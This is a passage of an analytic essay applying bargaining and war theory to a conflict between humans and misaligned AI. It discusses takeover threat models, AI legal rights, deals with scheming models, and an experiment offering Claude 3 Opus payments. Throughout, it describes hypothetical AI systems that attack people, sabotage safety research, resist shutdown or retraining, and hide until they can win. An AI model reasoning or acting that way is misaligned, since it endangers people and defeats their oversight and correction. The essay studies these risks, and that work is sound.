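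People would at least learn something about the AI's strength from an attack. If strength were the only thing in doubt, this might make them less overconfident and bring a deal closer.

### When one side is growing stronger

Now suppose the two sides divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle both divisions and destroy a fifth of everything. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning now and will have a 90 percent chance next year.

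Humans who fight now can expect 90 percent of 160, or 144. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 72 from a war and would accept nothing less, which leaves humans 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 128 to them, and they do better to attack. The AI would promise to take less next year but would have no reason to keep that promise. If it sees the attack coming, it may strike first.

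If the AI's chances were to rise only to 60 percent, peace could be worth as much as 152 to humans, and they could reasonably wait. The size and speed of the change therefore matter a great deal. Goldstein expects large, fast changes because more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better ones. He proposes capping the growth of their capabilities.

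Some compromises would themselves shift power, weakening the AI if it accepts an off switch or strengthening it if it wins the right to improve itself. Cebul and colleagues found that people trusted a stronger country's promises less even when there had been no violence. An AI that kept improving itself would face that distrust again each time it grew stronger.

### Missing limits on the fighting

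Enemies who fail to avoid a war can sometimes still limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, it makes sense for a side to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations around conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline, the ban on poison gas or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits usually work because both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. Its data centres may even be in those cities.

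Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that enemies publish lists of what they would destroy in return for each attack. The loss of a human city might be answered by destroying a particular cluster of computers. The two sides could be very different, as long as each had something the other could destroy, although people who relied on the computers would suffer too. An AI that began by killing civilians would have broken the most familiar limit, the one against killing civilians, before anyone could agree on it.

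### What an attack would reveal about aims

People would learn from an attack that the system was willing to hurt them and had got past its developer's controls. Their conclusions about its aims would depend on what they already believed. Suppose that systems bent on taking over are four times as likely to attack as systems with modest goals. Someone who had thought there was a 5 percent chance that this system wanted to take over should raise that to about 17 percent, and someone who had thought the chance was 50 percent should raise it to 80 percent.

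But the difference between the two kinds of system may be much smaller than fourfold. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that even an AI with a modest goal has reason to attack as destructively as it can. If it killed only the chief executive trying to shut it down, a much broader coalition would retaliate, so it would do better to disable everyone who might intervene.

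If they are right, people could learn a lot about the AI's situation from a devastating attack, but little about its final goal. Those who concluded that it valued their destruction for its own sake might be making the mistake Abrahms describes. But correcting the mistake wouldn't make them much safer, because an AI that only wants to run its own calculations, but thinks it must disempower humanity to be left in peace, is as dangerous as one that hates people. To stop, it would need a believable promise that people wouldn't shut it down afterwards, and they would be very reluctant to give one.

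An AI that could have done more damage and chose not to would give better evidence of modest aims. But people would struggle to tell whether it had chosen to stop or had run out of ways to continue.

The AI could say that its goals were modest, but so could any system that writes fluently. It would be more convincing if it did something that would set back an ambitious system much more than a modest one, such as revealing the security holes it had found and the secret signals its copies used. If 60 percent of modest systems would do this and only 10 percent of ambitious ones, the person who had become 80 percent sure that the AI was ambitious should drop to 40 percent. But an ambitious system could reveal nine holes and keep the tenth. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly notes that people may be unable to verify that an AI isn't holding something back for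 later.

### Inspection, copies and successors

A company can examine every number inside its own AI model, while a government has no such direct access to an enemy's intentions. According to Goldstein, though, examining models has so far given people little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that part of a model's reward could wait until people can understand what motivated it, in the expectation that better tools will eventually make this possible.

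The most important difference from the historical cases is that people might be able to inspect an AI's thoughts. If inspection became reliable, an AI with modest aims could prove that they were modest in a way no armed group ever could. But an AI that expects people to read its thoughts during negotiations may refuse to negotiate, since they could find out the lowest offer it would accept, or retrain it once they knew what it wanted. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests giving the AI a private place to think, which would make it easier to negotiate with but would also make its aims harder to verify.

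Salib and Goldstein treat millions of copies of a model as a single actor if they share the same goals and can coordinate. One agreement might then cover all of them, which would be simpler than making peace with a movement full of rival factions. However, Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that a deal with one copy may not bind the others. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, so that every copy knows the terms. After an attack, people would still have to decide whether to trust copies that had taken no part in it.

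Successors are less likely to share the attacker's goals, especially if developers deliberately change the training data between generations, as Redwood Research suggests. That gives an AI a reason to deal with humans now, because it can't count on the next model to reward it for staying hostile. It also means the next model has no particular reason to honour its predecessor's promises, so a settlement would have to be worth keeping for each new generation of AI.

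### Legal rights and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace worth more to both sides than victory. They start with a situation where each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human "attack" includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. Their argument depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes, not on the exact numbers.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
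|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual war. On this view, the law makes the problem worse because an AI is its developer's property and the developer may delete it at will. Threatening to punish the AI for bad behaviour adds little, since it already expects the worst.

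Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. A court could then enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but not an agreement not to overthrow humanity, because there might be no courts left if the AI broke it. A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't solve the problem either, because an AI would expect humans to abandon it as honouring it became more burdensome.

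In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Neither side then wants to attack as long as it expects the other to keep trading. If it expects an attack, it should still attack first, so the two sides need a way to reassure each other. Salib and Goldstein think the law could provide one.

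They mention in a footnote that if the two sides valued later gains less than immediate ones, they would need more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade yields a gain of 3 and has a chance r of being the last, the expected total is 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only when r is below 0.06 percent. If each trade instead yielded 300, trading would remain worthwhile until r reached 6 percent.

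Suppose that before an attack people had put r at 0.03 percent, which made future trade worth 10,000 to them. If the attack persuades them that r is 0.3 percent, trade is worth only 1,000, and they have a strong reason to destroy the AI while they can. They would have this reason even if they didn't think the AI hated them, as long as they thought the arrangement probably wouldn't last.

Salib and Goldstein expect much the same reaction. If an AI with legal rights tried and failed to disempower humanity, they think people would probably unite around the view that sharing the world with AIs was no longer safe, and that the AI's rights would not stop them from acting on it. Their proposal is therefore meant to prevent a first attack, and they don't expect it to survive one.

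Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Research found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people expected their trading partners to become vastly more capable within a few years.

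An AI would also keep trading only while humans had something to offer. They might still have something to offer even after it surpassed them at everything, because it could pay people to maintain its servers and spend its own time on much more valuable work. But the trade would end if keeping people alive used energy that the AI valued more than their work.

An AI with property could buy weapons, influence or the means to improve itself. To limit this risk, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and make them report how they used their computing power. They also argue that rights would mostly reduce the danger from moderately powerful systems, because conflict with these is "practically assured" without rights. But if many such systems would have behaved well anyway, giving them property could add a new risk without reducing the risk of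 conflict.

### Paying systems that are too weak to win

More recent proposals concern AI systems that have little chance of taking over but could help prevent a later system from doing so. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which a misaligned model quietly sabotages safety research but never attempts a takeover, because it would fail, and its successor then takes over. The company could have offered the earlier model money to stop the sabotage and reveal that it was misaligned. A foundation would have held the money for whatever harmless purposes the model chose.

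The less an AI believes an offer, the larger the offer must be to dissuade it from attempting a takeover. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers offering an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50 percent chance that humans will keep the promise, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it can't trust its evidence, the offer is worth 12.5 percent of future resources to it. Promising half of everything might therefore dissuade the AI from a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, but not from one with a 20 percent chance.

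An AI that wants much less is far easier to satisfy. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case for making credible offers to such AIs was extremely strong. But *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that an AI content with a millionth of the universe's resources would probably get them anyway if humans stayed in control, so an explicit promise adds less than it seems to. A rough calculation in the same notes suggests that a company pledging 10 percent of its shares to AI systems might reduce the risk of a takeover by about 1 percent in relative terms.

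AI systems also have unusually good reasons to doubt what people tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that humans routinely lie to them during tests and control much of what they see and believe. It proposes that companies state when they intend to be honest. An AI might also fear that people would later take its money back, or that the company lacked the authority to make the offer. *A taxonomy of barriers* adds that there may be only a short period when an AI is strong enough to be worth paying but still weak enough to accept.

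Transformer describes a small experiment in which researchers from Redwood Research and Anthropic offered a model, Claude 3 Opus, a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In one version they promised to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than three-quarters of the time, and they paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection with the Anthropic employee responsible for model welfare. The experiment shows that a model may respond to an offer, but it doesn't show that a model capable of seizing power would.

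Payments could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might teach an AI to scheme and keep the evidence. After an attack that killed people, any payment would look like a reward for violence, and a government would struggle to defend it to voters, even if the terms were sensible.

### Systems that don't need to bargain

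All of this assumes that the AI wants something from people. A reader of Goldstein's introduction to his paper objected that a vastly superior AI might be like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein accepts that his model doesn't cover such systems, which would have no need to bargain with people.

Abrahms's argument has the same limit, because it is about coercion, which works only if the target decides to give in. An AI that can take the computers and power stations it needs by force doesn't need people to believe its promises. Their distrust could still hurt it by making them resist together, but only if they had the time and means to do so.

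The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that gains control without open hostility, by waiting or by subtle sabotage. People can't infer aims from an attack they never see, and nothing prompts them to unite against it.

### What a modest system could expect

The argument matters most for a system that has modest goals, needs people's cooperation and isn't sure it could win. Suppose such a system values getting everything it wants at 100 and being shut down at 0, and considers making a limited attack and then demanding what it wants. If people believed it wanted only what it demanded, they might grant the demand 60 percent of the time and otherwise shut the system down, so the attack would be worth 60. If they inferred extreme aims from the attack and granted the demand only 20 percent of the time, the attack would be worth 20.

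If the system could expect 40 from continuing to cooperate, the inference people would draw from an attack would determine whether attacking was worthwhile. A system that could foresee their reaction would not attack. But if it expected its developer to replace it soon, cooperation might be worth only 10, and it would attack even though people would probably misunderstand it. Rights, payments and credible promises could therefore help prevent an attack by making cooperation more valuable, as long as they came before any violence.

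The same system might also consider trying to take over completely. With a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt would be worth 50, more than cooperation offers. People's inferences about its aims would change this choice only if the resulting resistance lowered its chance of success below 40 percent.

People's tendency to read extreme aims into violence should discourage some AI systems from using limited attacks to win concessions. It protects much less against a system that expects to win outright. It could even make matters worse, because a system that knows people will treat a small attack as a war for survival has more reason to hide until it can win such a war.
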